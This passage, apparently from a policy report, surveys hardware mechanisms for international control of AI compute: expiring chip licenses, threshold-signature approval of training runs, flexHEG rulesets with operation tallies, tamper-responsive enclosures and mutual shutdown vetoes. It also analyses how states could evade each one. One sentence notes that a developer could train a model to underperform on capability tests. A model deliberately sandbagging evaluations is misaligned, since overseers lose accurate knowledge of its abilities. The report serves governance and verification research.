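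Petrie's newer design would close this route by wiring the regulator's public key into the circuit, where no update can change it. Each government would then have to trust the chip's design and manufacture. He proposed auditing the final design and physically examining a random sample of chips. Because the key is permanent, if the licensing authority lost its secret key, every chip that depended on it would stop permanently. He recommended keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places to prevent this, and using different keys for different batches to limit the damage if a key were stolen.

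A state would also be a much stronger opponent than a smuggler. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work, even if the features are not perfectly secure. That is reasonable for export controls, because a few thousand unlocked chips spread among many holders do limited harm. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to resist a secret project with a billion-dollar budget, and treated a state that openly unlocks its own chips as a more ambitious case.

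Ansari is somewhat more optimistic about states, because even a government with specialized laboratories would find it economically implausible to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is a backdoor, a hidden means of access inserted during design or production that works on every chip. Ansari therefore argues that locks do not have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies on seals and inspections for nuclear material. This would deter a government that wants to cheat in secret, but not one that has announced its departure and no longer cares what inspectors find.

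Licensing by a rival would also reveal a lot, because an application lists chip IDs and a regulator may ask for the owner, location and purpose too. An American company might give this information to the US Commerce Department, but the Chinese army would be unlikely to send it to Washington. Ansari rates remote disablement as requiring R&D on the technical side. On the political side, Ansari rates it as speculative, because states that import chips would resist letting a foreign government withhold licenses as a weapon.

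### Locks that close only after a breach

A government that would never ask a rival for permission every month might accept a device that disables its assets only if it violates a commitment. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. In their sketch, important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, would lock or deteriorate if there were credible evidence that the United States had launched a first strike, an attack meant to prevent retaliation. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centers when a system detects such a strike. Violating some other commitment could also be the trigger, so a training run above an agreed cap could set off the same response.

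Chips with expiring licenses stop unless someone renews the license, while chips with automatic degradation keep running normally until an alarm goes off. An alarm that worked perfectly would allow a smaller breakout than a 30-day license, because it would take effect at once and limit the state to the work done before detection. But if the alarm failed, nothing would stop the chips. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore try to suppress the alarm, whereas blocking messages to licensed chips would only make them stop sooner.

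The rival could abuse a licensing system by simply withholding a signature, which would stop the chips, but to trigger automatic degradation it would have to produce convincing false evidence of a breach. Patell and Guest think that forging a properly authenticated message may be harder than jamming one. For physical sensors such as radar or seismic detectors, though, creating a false alarm may be easier than hiding a real event.

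The size of the penalty is difficult to settle because a large one is dangerous if the trigger can go off by mistake, while a small one will not deter a state that expects to gain a lot from the breach. Patell and Guest suggest adjusting how long the lock lasts and how quickly the assets deteriorate, instead of destroying them outright. They also consider letting someone halt the punishment, but a state powerful enough to need the restraint might exploit that exception.

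Even a well-judged penalty applies only to assets that carry the trigger, and the United States could build new AI systems without the trigger. The cost of replacing the locked assets would discourage this somewhat. Patell and Guest suggest, more speculatively, that the trigger could also respond to attempts to build unrestricted systems, but the mechanism would then have to detect those attempts, which a state would have strong reason to hide.

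## Training runs that need several states' signatures

Governments could use a technical lock to keep large training runs from starting without joint approval. The lock would apply only to those runs, whereas an expiring license covers everything a chip does, and it would act before a breach, whereas an automatic penalty acts afterward. Sastry and colleagues proposed that chips begin a large training run only after several parties had all approved it with digital signatures. They called the idea speculative and thought that only extreme risks might justify it.

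The coded locks on American nuclear weapons have been cited as a precedent for requiring several states' signatures on a training run, though the two-key Thor missiles in Britain are a closer match. Launching a Thor required both keys, but cryptography can also allow some of the key holders to approve a run without the rest.

### Splitting a key

Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and three states should hold it so that any two can use it but no single state can. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. State 1 receives the height of the line at x = 1, which is 10. State 2 receives 13 and State 3 receives 16. Two points fix a line, so any two states can trace it back to x = 0:

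- States 1 and 2: 2 × 10 − 13 = 7
- States 2 and 3: 3 × 13 − 2 × 16 = 7
- States 1 and 3: (3 × 10 − 16) ÷ 2 = 7

A single share reveals nothing about the key. State 1 knows that the line passes through 10, but so does a line that starts at 0 with slope 10, or one that starts at 5 with slope 5. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, so State 1 can't rule any of them out. Real schemes choose keys from a range so large that nobody could try them all. A rule that needs three signers uses a curve that three points determine.

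Putting the key back together would defeat the purpose, because whoever did it would know the whole key and could sign alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen et al., 2025) describes the general method. Each signer uses its share to make a partial signature on an agreed message, and enough partial signatures combine into one that anyone can check against a single public key.

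FROST, a widely used scheme of this kind, builds on signatures of the form

s = r + c × key

Here r is a random number for one-time use and c is a number calculated from the message and from a public counterpart of r. Suppose c is 5, State 1 picks 4 as its random number and State 2 picks 6. Each state multiplies its share by c and by the factor it had in the sum 2 × 10 − 13:

- State 1: 4 + 5 × 2 × 10 = 104, which is 2 modulo 17
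- State 2: 6 − 5 × 13 = −59, which is 9 modulo 17
- Combined signature: 2 + 9 = 11

Someone who knew the key would get the same result, since 10 + 5 × 7 = 45, which is 11 modulo 17. But no machine held the 7, and the random numbers hide the shares. The states do not need a trusted party to choose the key either. Each can draw its own line and send each of the others a different point on it. Each state then adds up the points it has. The key is the sum of the three lines' starting values, and each state knows only its own.

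A combined signature does not show who signed. If governments want a public record of which states approved a run, each state could sign separately and the chip could count the signatures.

### What the choice of k decides

Under a k-of-n rule, a run goes ahead with k signatures, so n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it.

| Rule | Refusals that block a run | Holders that can be out of reach | Result |
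|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 0 | Each state has a veto |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 0 | Each of the three has a veto |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 | Two states can overrule one |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | A simple majority decides |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 1 | One state cannot block alone, but two can |

Raising k also protects against spies, who would have to steal k shares to forge an approval.

If the United States, China and Britain held the keys and any two could approve a training run, Washington and London could approve an American run over Beijing's objection, and China would have little reason to regard the United States as bound. Replacing Britain with a neutral state would put that state under great pressure from both sides, and either power could still be overruled. Rivals would therefore probably insist that no run proceed without their own signatures. The chips could, for example, require an American signature,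 a Chinese signature and any two of five others. The additional states could not break a deadlock between the two powers, because they could only block runs that both had approved.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considered similar rules for a joint AI project between the United States and its allies: unanimity, one vote per state, or votes weighted partly by funding. Giving a large contributor several key shares would produce the weighted version. Belfield thought these rules could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, and that Washington would more likely consult its allies and then decide alone. If the United States would not share such decisions with allies, it seems unlikely to share them with China. However, an agreement between rivals would give Washington a veto over Chinese runs, which Belfield's project does not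 offer.

### From declaration to start

Suppose a treaty requires American and Chinese signatures for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and an American company wants to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. In outline, the request could proceed like this:

1. The company writes a declaration that lists the chip IDs, the maximum number of operations, the dates, and the code and data it will use. From this file it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
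2. Reviewers in Washington and Beijing examine the declaration, or the parts that the treaty lets them see.
3. Each government that approves signs the fingerprint.
4. The company loads the declaration and the signatures onto its chips. Each chip recomputes the fingerprint, checks both signatures, finds its own ID on the list and records the declaration as used.
5. The chips exchange encryption keys with the other chips on the list, so that no other chip can read the data they send.
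6. The run starts, and the chips halt it when it reaches the maximum.

The key exchange in step 5 could follow a protocol in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In that protocol, a security processor at each chip requests permission to communicate with a list of other chips and receives an approval certificate and those chips' public keys. Encrypting all traffic on the fast links between H100 chips would take roughly 3 percent of their computing power.

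Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so governments would have time for weeks of review. But a signature at the start covers the whole run. At 40 percent of peak speed, the company's run would last nearly five months. If relations between the signing states collapsed on the second day, the chips would keep running with valid approval.

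The governments could approve the run in ten parts of about two weeks each. If their agreement collapsed, the company would have at most two weeks of approved work left. But Beijing could wait until the company had paid for nine parts and then demand a concession for the tenth signature.

### Whether the job that runs is the job they signed

The signatures prove only that two governments approved a file. A company could win approval for a weather model and then train a language model with the same number of operations. The chips must therefore confirm that the running job is the approved one, and this check is the weakest part of the scheme.

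In a design from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an operator who loads a job declares whether it will train or run a model, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model, the training data and the users' data. System software then checks that the model, data and code have the required properties. The check is only as reliable as the software, so the design assumes chips that show evidence of tampering when they start. An operator could still connect compliant chips to chips without the check and move data through those unrecorded. To prevent this, each compliant chip could require a certificate from every chip it works with.

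*Technical Options* describes a more detailed check. The developer declares the job as a series of elementary operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the security processor recomputes a random portion of each result to confirm that the chip did what the developer declared. When the operations are fixed in advance, the developer can declare them all before the run starts and the governments can sign the full list. Developers of "mixture of experts" models would instead have to declare operations as the chips perform them, because these models send each piece of text through different parts of the network depending on its content.

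Each chip might then produce about 10 kilobytes of log per second. That is one gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips and ten for a million, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. The chips would have to divide the checking among themselves or keep only a summary, such as a running count of operations, which is small enough for every chip to hold. States can therefore tie a signature to the size of a run much more firmly than to its purpose.

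Current chips can do little of this. Ansari, relying on work from 2025, reported that the attestation features on Nvidia's H100 did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. Until chips support this, the signatories could rerun parts of the declared job afterward to check it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that would require a data center that every party trusted not to leak the company's secrets, which would be difficult to build.

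### Split runs and work that does not look like training

A developer could try to avoid the signature requirement by staying below the threshold. It could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save it, and continue from the saved copy in a second run of the same size. It could also divide one run among several data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* mentions sites of perhaps 5,000 chips that together carry out a large run.

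The counting method in *Technical Options* would help against both. Each device keeps a tally of all the operations, on any chip in the cluster, that could have influenced the data it holds. If the tally stayed with a saved model when another cluster took it over, the two runs of 9 × 10²⁵ would count as 1.8 × 10²⁶ and need signatures. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to count. Nearly every model trained on AI-written text would need approval if the small model inherited the large one's whole tally, but developers could easily use distillation to avoid the rule if it inherited nothing.

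States could respond by lowering the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. If every run of that size needed two governments' signatures, reviewers would receive a very large number of small requests.

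Much of reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use of a model. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The attempts alone can use a great deal of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* proposes capping the connections between small groups of, for instance, 128 chips, so that the groups can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a model together. Such a cap might not stop reinforcement learning, because the groups that produce the attempts mostly send out text, but it would slow the delivery of updated copies of the model to them.

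A finished model can also perform better without further training if it uses more computing to answer questions. Sastry and colleagues wanted votes and vetoes to cover the riskiest jobs that run finished models, as well as training runs. The draft treaty concentrates on training, on the grounds that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. Governments could not sign millions of separate requests, but they could approve a particular model for a particular cluster and require a new signature for any change. They would then supervise a company's daily business rather than one or two decisions a year.

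### What the signatories may read

Governments need information about a training run to judge it, but a company's training plan may be so confidential that only a few employees have seen all of it. Sastry and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove that its plan stays below 5 × 10²⁶ operations while keeping the planned figure secret.

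Proving something about a short plan is much easier than proving that months of computation followed it. Ansari reports that the researcher Yonadav Shavit found zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at that scale and proposed checking the computation on a neutral cluster that both sides trust instead.

The proofs also work only for precise statements, such as "fewer than 10²⁷ operations", and not for ones like "unlikely to produce a dangerous model". If the signatories want to judge danger for themselves, they have to read the plan, and Chinese officials would then learn how leading American companies train their models. *Technical Options* discusses giving regulators detailed logs only after a delay, when the secrets in them have lost some of their value. These logs would help with audits but would arrive too late to inform the decision to sign.

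### What a veto protects, and what it gives away

The case for requiring several signatures is that one mistaken developer can harm everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of judging a dangerous run to be safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 65 percent. If two governments must also approve each run, and each government misjudges a dangerous run 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 percent. This assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic when all the reviewers read the same documents.

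Requiring more signatures also blocks more harmless runs. If each signatory independently and wrongly refuses one safe run in ten, two signatories with vetoes will block 19 percent of safe runs and five will block 41 percent. Sastry and colleagues warned that a veto can concentrate enormous power in each party that holds it, and noted that some well-meant veto systems have held up progress toward their designers' own goals. In AI, a veto could delay a model meant for cyber defense or AI safety research.

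A rival may refuse to sign for strategic reasons rather than by mistake. Beijing could refuse every American run in order to catch up, or offer its signature in return for lower tariffs. If both countries regularly need approval, each has a reason to be fair, because the other can retaliate at its next request. A state with no large runs planned doesn't have this reason, and the state that is behind gains most from a freeze.

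Any state could also leave the agreement on its own and end all large runs by refusing to sign. The locked chips on both sides would no longer run any job above the threshold, though they would continue with smaller work. People who want a lasting pause might welcome this. A government that feared falling behind would want a way to release its chips, and its rivals would want to be sure it could not do so alone.

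### Permissions held in escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it when agreed conditions are met. Patell and Guest consider escrow for money, other assets and AI chips. In their most promising version, the United States would place many of its chips in a country where it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, that country could seize or destroy the chips.

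Under the same arrangement, China, for example, could sign a permission for an American run in advance and leave it with a neutral body, which would release it once the model had passed agreed safety tests. China could then no longer demand more concessions at the last minute. A state could also deposit its key share, to be used if its government failed to answer a request within, say, 30 days.

Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with escrow, and all of them carry over to permissions.

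The parties have to agree on when the holder returns what it holds. A state that gets its money back on a fixed date can wait for that date and then break its promise. Chips avoid this problem because they can stay abroad indefinitely while their owner uses them. For permissions, the parties would need a release condition, and someone would have to decide whether a run has met it. The neutral body would have something close to a veto unless it shared that decision with others under another k-of-n rule.

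The states also have to agree on how much to deposit. Choosing an amount of money poses the same problem as setting any other penalty, but with permissions the danger is depositing too many. Ten permissions for 10²⁶ FLOP each would put a total of 10²⁷ FLOP beyond the signer's control.

Finally, a powerful state might take back its deposit by force, although the holder could destroy money or chips as soon as it noticed an attack. Signed permissions are easier to steal because a thief only has to copy them. The signers could make copies nearly worthless by naming the chips, the plan and an expiry date in each permission. A stolen key share is worse than a stolen permission because the thief can use it to help sign anything.

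### How close any of this is

Ansari rates multiparty approval of training runs "speculative," the lowest of four feasibility grades and one below the grade for hardware-enforced licenses. As of April 2026, Ansari found no prototype and listed open questions about how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do when one does not respond, and how much delay approval would add.

The cryptography itself should add almost no delay. In a test by İşler and colleagues, a prototype that uses threshold signatures to prove who took part in training a model added 0.97 seconds to each round of joint training. The prototype did not approve or block any runs, but a delay of about a second would be negligible for governments that take weeks to review a plan.

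A signatory that doesn't respond is a harder problem. If silence counts as refusal, a state can block a run without giving a reason, and a cyberattack on its signing office could block the run too. If silence counts as consent, an attacker can obtain the state's approval by cutting off the office. A rule that requires only two of three signatures still works with one signatory missing, but it removes the individual vetoes that rivals would probably demand.

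*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would require approval before training. But an authority can grant approval on paper without any lock on the chips. The draft treaty would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, while its members develop tamper-resistant mechanisms to take over part of the inspectors' work. Inspectors could report an unapproved run soon after it began, but on foreign soil they could stop it only if the host government let them.

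## Chips that enforce a jointly written set of rules

When several governments must sign each large training run, they have to review each one, and any of them can hold it up for reasons unrelated to safety. They could instead agree on rules once and have the chips apply them to every run. Petrie and colleagues developed this idea in a three-part study of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, published in April 2025. David Dalrymple, one of the group, came up with the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the study. A flexHEG device can report on a chip's work, and it can also enforce a ruleset, which is a list of rules about permitted computations. Only an agreed group of states can change the ruleset.

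### Inside the enclosure

The AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer whose design is public. In the strongest version, all data and instructions that enter or leave the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can therefore measure the chip's work, encrypt the results and cut the chip off.

The safest place for the guarantee processor is on the AI chip, but putting it there requires the chipmaker's cooperation and a new chip design. Outside engineers could more easily replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. A network card handles only the data that crosses the wider network, so it would have to read the AI chip's memory to get the rest, and an attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

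The enclosure wall could contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if anyone drills through it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery would keep them working when someone unplugs the device. If the sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign statements about itself or decrypt data from other devices.

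Erasing the keys is enough for verification, because other states will notice that the signed statements have stopped. But a state that openly breaks its promise only wants the computing power, so the tamper response must also ruin the AI chip. Designers could build thousands of microscopic fuses into the chip, or add capacitors that discharge a destructive voltage into it. The capacitors would also work with existing chips, but the fuses have to be part of the original design.

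A self-destruct circuit would endanger its owner if a rival could set it off over a network. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the destruction circuit entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message could trigger them. A rival that found a flaw in the guarantee processor might still be able to halt the chips, but not destroy them.

Sealing a powerful chip is difficult. Some AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and coolant has to get in without leaving a path for tools. The hardware also fails often. When Meta trained a large model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. If technicians cannot open an enclosure, it needs spare chips inside.

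Small security processors already have enclosures of this kind. In April 2025 four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the US government's standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that attackers with a state's resources can probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. For a state that needs many chips, that cost determines whether the attack is worthwhile. At $1,000 per chip, a government could free 100,000 chips for $100 million. At $100,000 per chip, it would pay $10 billion and would probably do better to build new chips.

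### One rule, from signature to halt

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Engineers write the cap into the guarantee processor's firmware, and each of the three parties examines the code and signs its fingerprint. When a data center operator tries to install the new version, the processor checks the signatures against three public keys stored in it during assembly. It counts each signer only once, so a second American signature cannot stand in for a Chinese one. If a signature is missing, the processor rejects the update.

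No single device can tell how big a run is. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 devices gives each of them 10²¹ operations, about 29 days of work at 40 percent of peak speed, and each device's share looks like ordinary matrix multiplication. The devices therefore have to pool their counts. The running tally in *Technical Options*, which would also catch a run split in two, works like this:

1. Each device switches off for long enough to lose whatever its memory held. It then starts a log with a new session number and a count of zero.
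2. Whenever it sends data to another device, it attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving device adds any sessions that were missing from its own log. For sessions it already has, it keeps the higher count.
4. The device adds up its log and blocks any operation that would take the total past the cap.

Separate entries keep the devices from counting the same work twice:

| Event | Log on device A | Log on device B |
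|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | B 0 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 (total 3,000) |
| B sends its result back to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 (total 3,000) | A 2,000, B 1,000 (total 3,000) |

With a single running total, device A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reached 5,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so the log for a million devices is roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that devices exchange during training.

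The log contains session numbers and counts but nothing about the model's design or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The devices encrypt their traffic, so outsiders cannot read even the log. At the end of the run, the devices can condense the log into a signed statement that training the model took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP. A government that trusts the devices would not need this statement, only attestation of which ruleset they are running.

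A developer might try to cheat by taking a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back as new training data, so that the operations already used to train it go uncounted. To prevent this, each device would log a fingerprint of all data that comes in from outside. Auditors could vouch for the data, or the device could accept only data whose fingerprint had been published months earlier. *Technical Options* estimates that with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ in steps would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of data, such as users' questions, could enter immediately, but the devices would have to tally them so that nobody could bring in a model piece by piece.

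Training on selected answers could still use far more computing than the log shows. If 1,000 devices each attempt a problem and only the successful one passes on its answer, the model's count omits the work of the other 999. A developer could also train several expert networks separately, each below the cap, and combine them into one system that routes every question to the right expert. The devices have no simple way to detect that a model is part of a larger one.

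Petrie and colleagues expect small experts to perform worse than one large model, and they would set limits low enough to allow for such workarounds. They would also allow for owners training models further or merging them on ordinary chips once the models leave the sealed devices. They think this is unlikely to add more capability than a tenfold increase in computing would, so states that want to rule out whatever a 10²⁷ FLOP run can produce might cap runs at 10²⁶ FLOP. Alternatively, the ruleset could require devices to encrypt the weights of large models so that only other sealed devices can read them.

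### Who may change the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends a small group of approvers who must all sign any change to the ruleset. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one approver's key. Because each approver has a veto, no state could easily use the ruleset for its own political ends, but the least cautious member could also block stricter rules. If four of five governments came to believe that runs above 10²⁵ FLOP were dangerous, a cap of 10²⁶ would stay in place until the fifth agreed.

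If a supermajority could change the rules, the group could tighten the cap over one member's objection, but it could also single that member out. Suppose seven states have one vote each and a change needs five votes. Five states could pass a rule that slows down Huawei's Ascend chips, which run mostly in China, and China could not stop them. Aarne and Petrie say states might collude this way over a political dispute or to force the leading AI state to share its technology. They know of no mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules.

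A state is safe from collusion only if it can block changes alone, which in this example takes three of the seven votes. If the United States and China each insisted on three, one vote would remain for everyone else. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for such a veto. They also give the counterargument that a majority able to overrule one state could keep a leading developer from blocking limits on itself. States might accept the risk of being overruled if none of them knew who would lead.

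An update can also change who approves later updates, so five colluding states could remove the other two from the list. *Technical Options* suggests setting different thresholds for different changes, which would reduce this danger. The approvers could require unanimity to add or remove a key holder and let a smaller majority move the cap within a fixed range, say from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Dalrymple's original concept placed permanent limits on future rulesets, so that no later version could, for instance, force devices to report to a government. Petrie and colleagues now consider this infeasible, at least for early devices. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language and write a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. A simpler protection is to make updates voluntary. Owners would then accept only looser rules, but they could also refuse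 repairs for security flaws.

Governments that reject joint rulemaking could still bind themselves temporarily. Petrie and colleagues describe a "binding commitment", in which an owner places its own chips under a ruleset that it cannot remove for a fixed period, and the devices prove this to others. Two rivals could take turns locking a tenth of their chips at a time, so that neither has to commit its whole stock first. If both agreed to renew well before the period ended, each would have warning of a missed renewal by the other while the old rules still applied.

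### How a member could leave

Under a joint ruleset, the chips in companies' data centers would keep enforcing the cap even if a government renounced the agreement and ordered its companies to ignore it. Aarne and Petrie count this among the most important advantages of a ruleset. A state with its own chip industry could still avoid the cap by making unlocked chips.

Suppose its factories deliver 30,000 of them a month, each as fast as an H100, and every chip joins the training run on arrival at 40 percent of peak speed. The state would finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about eight months, using 240,000 chips by the end. Quadrupling production would only halve that time, because the number of chips grows during the run. The other states would have until the run finished to respond, if they noticed the switch when it happened.

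States that import their chips cannot leave this way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. They note that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips in 2025.

A flaw in the firmware would allow a much faster exit. A government that has openly broken the agreement could assign thousands of specialists to look for one, and a single flaw might unlock every chip it owns. If the government found the flaw in secret, it could also refuse to sign the fix and escape the rules while its rivals remained bound. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make a joint ruleset unacceptable to important states, and it is one reason they consider a verification-only agreement probably more stable.

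### What a chip cannot judge

A guarantee processor has information about a computation but not about its purpose. An AI model that searches software for security holes does the same work whether its user wants to repair them or break in. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that a chip could reliably tell whether it is steering a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Police and intelligence agencies would still have to deal with most malicious uses.

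Rule writers would also have to define dangerous AI development before anyone understands it well. Operations are easy to count but a poor measure of danger, since better algorithms achieve more with each one. Tests of a model's abilities would be more informative. A device could run them periodically during training and block the run if the score passed a limit. However, a developer could train its model to do badly on them. The guarantee processor might be able to detect this, but Petrie and colleagues consider it very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets.

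Some useful rules do not require defining danger. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring developers to use a certain amount of computing to supervise each deployed model, while letting them choose the method. They also propose a compromise in which the chips block only the most dangerous kinds of training, and developers share verified test results for other powerful models.

Dalrymple had hoped for tamper-proof devices with no software errors, so reliable that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. In an appendix, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, conclude that this is probably infeasible, at least at first. If a chip cannot assess every danger itself, some authority needs information about the work it is doing. If nobody can fully trust a new enclosure, inspectors have to visit the chips, so they need a register of owners and locations. States would also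 have to trust whoever designs and makes the devices.

The same appendix raises political objections. Governments might see binding international rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and those who gained the power to write the rules might not choose to limit it. The appendix concludes that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea is probably to use the devices only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and without forced updates. Such devices would protect their owners well, but a state could leave whenever it liked once its commitments expired.

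### What exists, and how long the rest would take

By April 2025, engineers had built some of the parts. *Technical Options* mentions a flexHEG prototype that monitors an AI chip by measuring its power use very precisely. Other engineers had used the security features of existing chips to test a model without revealing the model to the testers or the test to the model's owner. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing hard-to-fake records of training.

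These systems measure, protect or record computations, but none enforces rules that several states wrote together. A chip that did would combine elements of hardware-enforced licenses and multiparty approval, and Ansari had found no prototype of either by April 2026.

*Technical Options* outlines a development project that would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Its estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of computations and the automatic checks total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The project would build an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering. Stronger protection is a lower priority because companies are expected to develop it themselves to guard their models. The result would therefore be more useful for verification than for restraining a state that openly breaks its promise.

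The study aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Its own estimates now put that out of reach for any project that has yet to start:

| Route | Estimated time | If work began in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware or added parts, if they fit easily into existing systems | 2 to 4 years | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
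| Parts built into new chips, until those replace older chips in frontier development | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Mid-2030 to late 2034 |

The longer estimate includes one to four years for chipmakers to change all the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for training the most advanced models. The second range assumes that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips keeps growing about 2.3-fold a year. If growth slowed, older chips would remain useful for longer, so an agreement that reduced chip purchases would also delay the point at which most of the relevant computing runs on locked chips.

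## Shutdown powers held over each other's data centers

Before chips can enforce a joint ruleset, rival governments have to agree on which computations are dangerous. They could avoid the need for that agreement by giving each side the power to switch off the other's AI chips. In the simplest mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie describe, each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI compute by withholding operating licenses. For example, China would sign the licenses that American chips need to run, and vice versa.

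Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use this power regularly. They see it mainly as leverage that a state falling behind could use to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They also mention a narrower veto that would cover only training runs that advance the frontier, or much larger deployments of existing models. This veto would not affect ordinary computing but would be harder to implement.

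A leading state would much rather make a smaller promise, such as not building missile defenses that could neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons. That might not satisfy a lagging state for long. If the leader's AI keeps improving, it may invent weapons that nobody thought to ban, and by then the lagging state will have lost much of the economic and military power it needs to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore think lagging states may push for something stronger, such as a mutual veto, while they still have that power.

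The agreement must also settle how many governments have to refuse before a chip stops. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would keep a single power from bullying smaller countries, but it would not bind the major states, since each could license its own chips.

### Consent to run

The most obvious kind of switch shuts a data center down on command. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, for example, suggests hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely once they exceed a threshold. But a government that had decided to break the agreement could block the command by first cutting the data center's outside connection.

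A credible switch therefore has to work like an expiring license, so that the chips stop unless the rival keeps renewing it. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, a term best known from trains, where the brakes come on if the driver lets go of a pedal. A state that cuts the cable to block the rival's signal then shuts down only its own chips.

Requiring license renewals instead of using a stop command moves the risk of accidents to the chips' owner. A data center keeps running if a stop command fails to arrive, but a working data center shuts down if a renewal does. Renewals also make a deliberate shutdown slower, because a refusal takes effect only as existing licenses run out.

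Each side would also have to trust the lock on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one bloc could build the tamper-resistant enclosures for the other bloc's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They would not do the same for the processor that checks the licenses. A bloc that built its rival's processor could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to restrict the rival's chips in ways the agreement did not allow.

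### In the chip, on the power line, or in an inspector's hands

A shutdown switch built into a chip stays with the chip when it is moved. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a government moved some of its chips to a secret site and claimed they had gone missing, a rival could deny licenses to those particular chips. However, hardware locks strong enough to resist a state do not exist yet.

The rival could instead control the electricity. A sealed circuit breaker on the data center's supply could cut the power whenever a signed renewal from the rival failed to arrive. For a hundred thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, the breaker would have to interrupt roughly 150 megawatts. This would work with chips that companies have already bought. But data centers have batteries and generators, so the breaker would have to sit between the chips and every source of power. If the host government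 no longer cared about being caught, its electricians could also wire around the breaker, probably within days. The breaker also wouldn't prevent the host from moving the chips to another site and running them there.

Resident inspectors need no new technology, but they cannot stop the host government from taking control of the data center. Each American officer at a British Thor missile site held a key that the missile needed, whereas an inspector who only observes has nothing the chips need to run. Inspectors mostly provide warning, because a government that expels them reveals that it is breaking the agreement.

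| Where the control sits | How the host gets out | Computing the host keeps after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| In each chip | Unlocks the chips, one by one or through a common flaw | Whatever the current licenses still allow |
| On the site's power supply | Rewires the building or moves the chips | All of it, after a delay for the work |
| With resident inspectors | Expels them | All of it, at once |

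### MIRI's draft treaty

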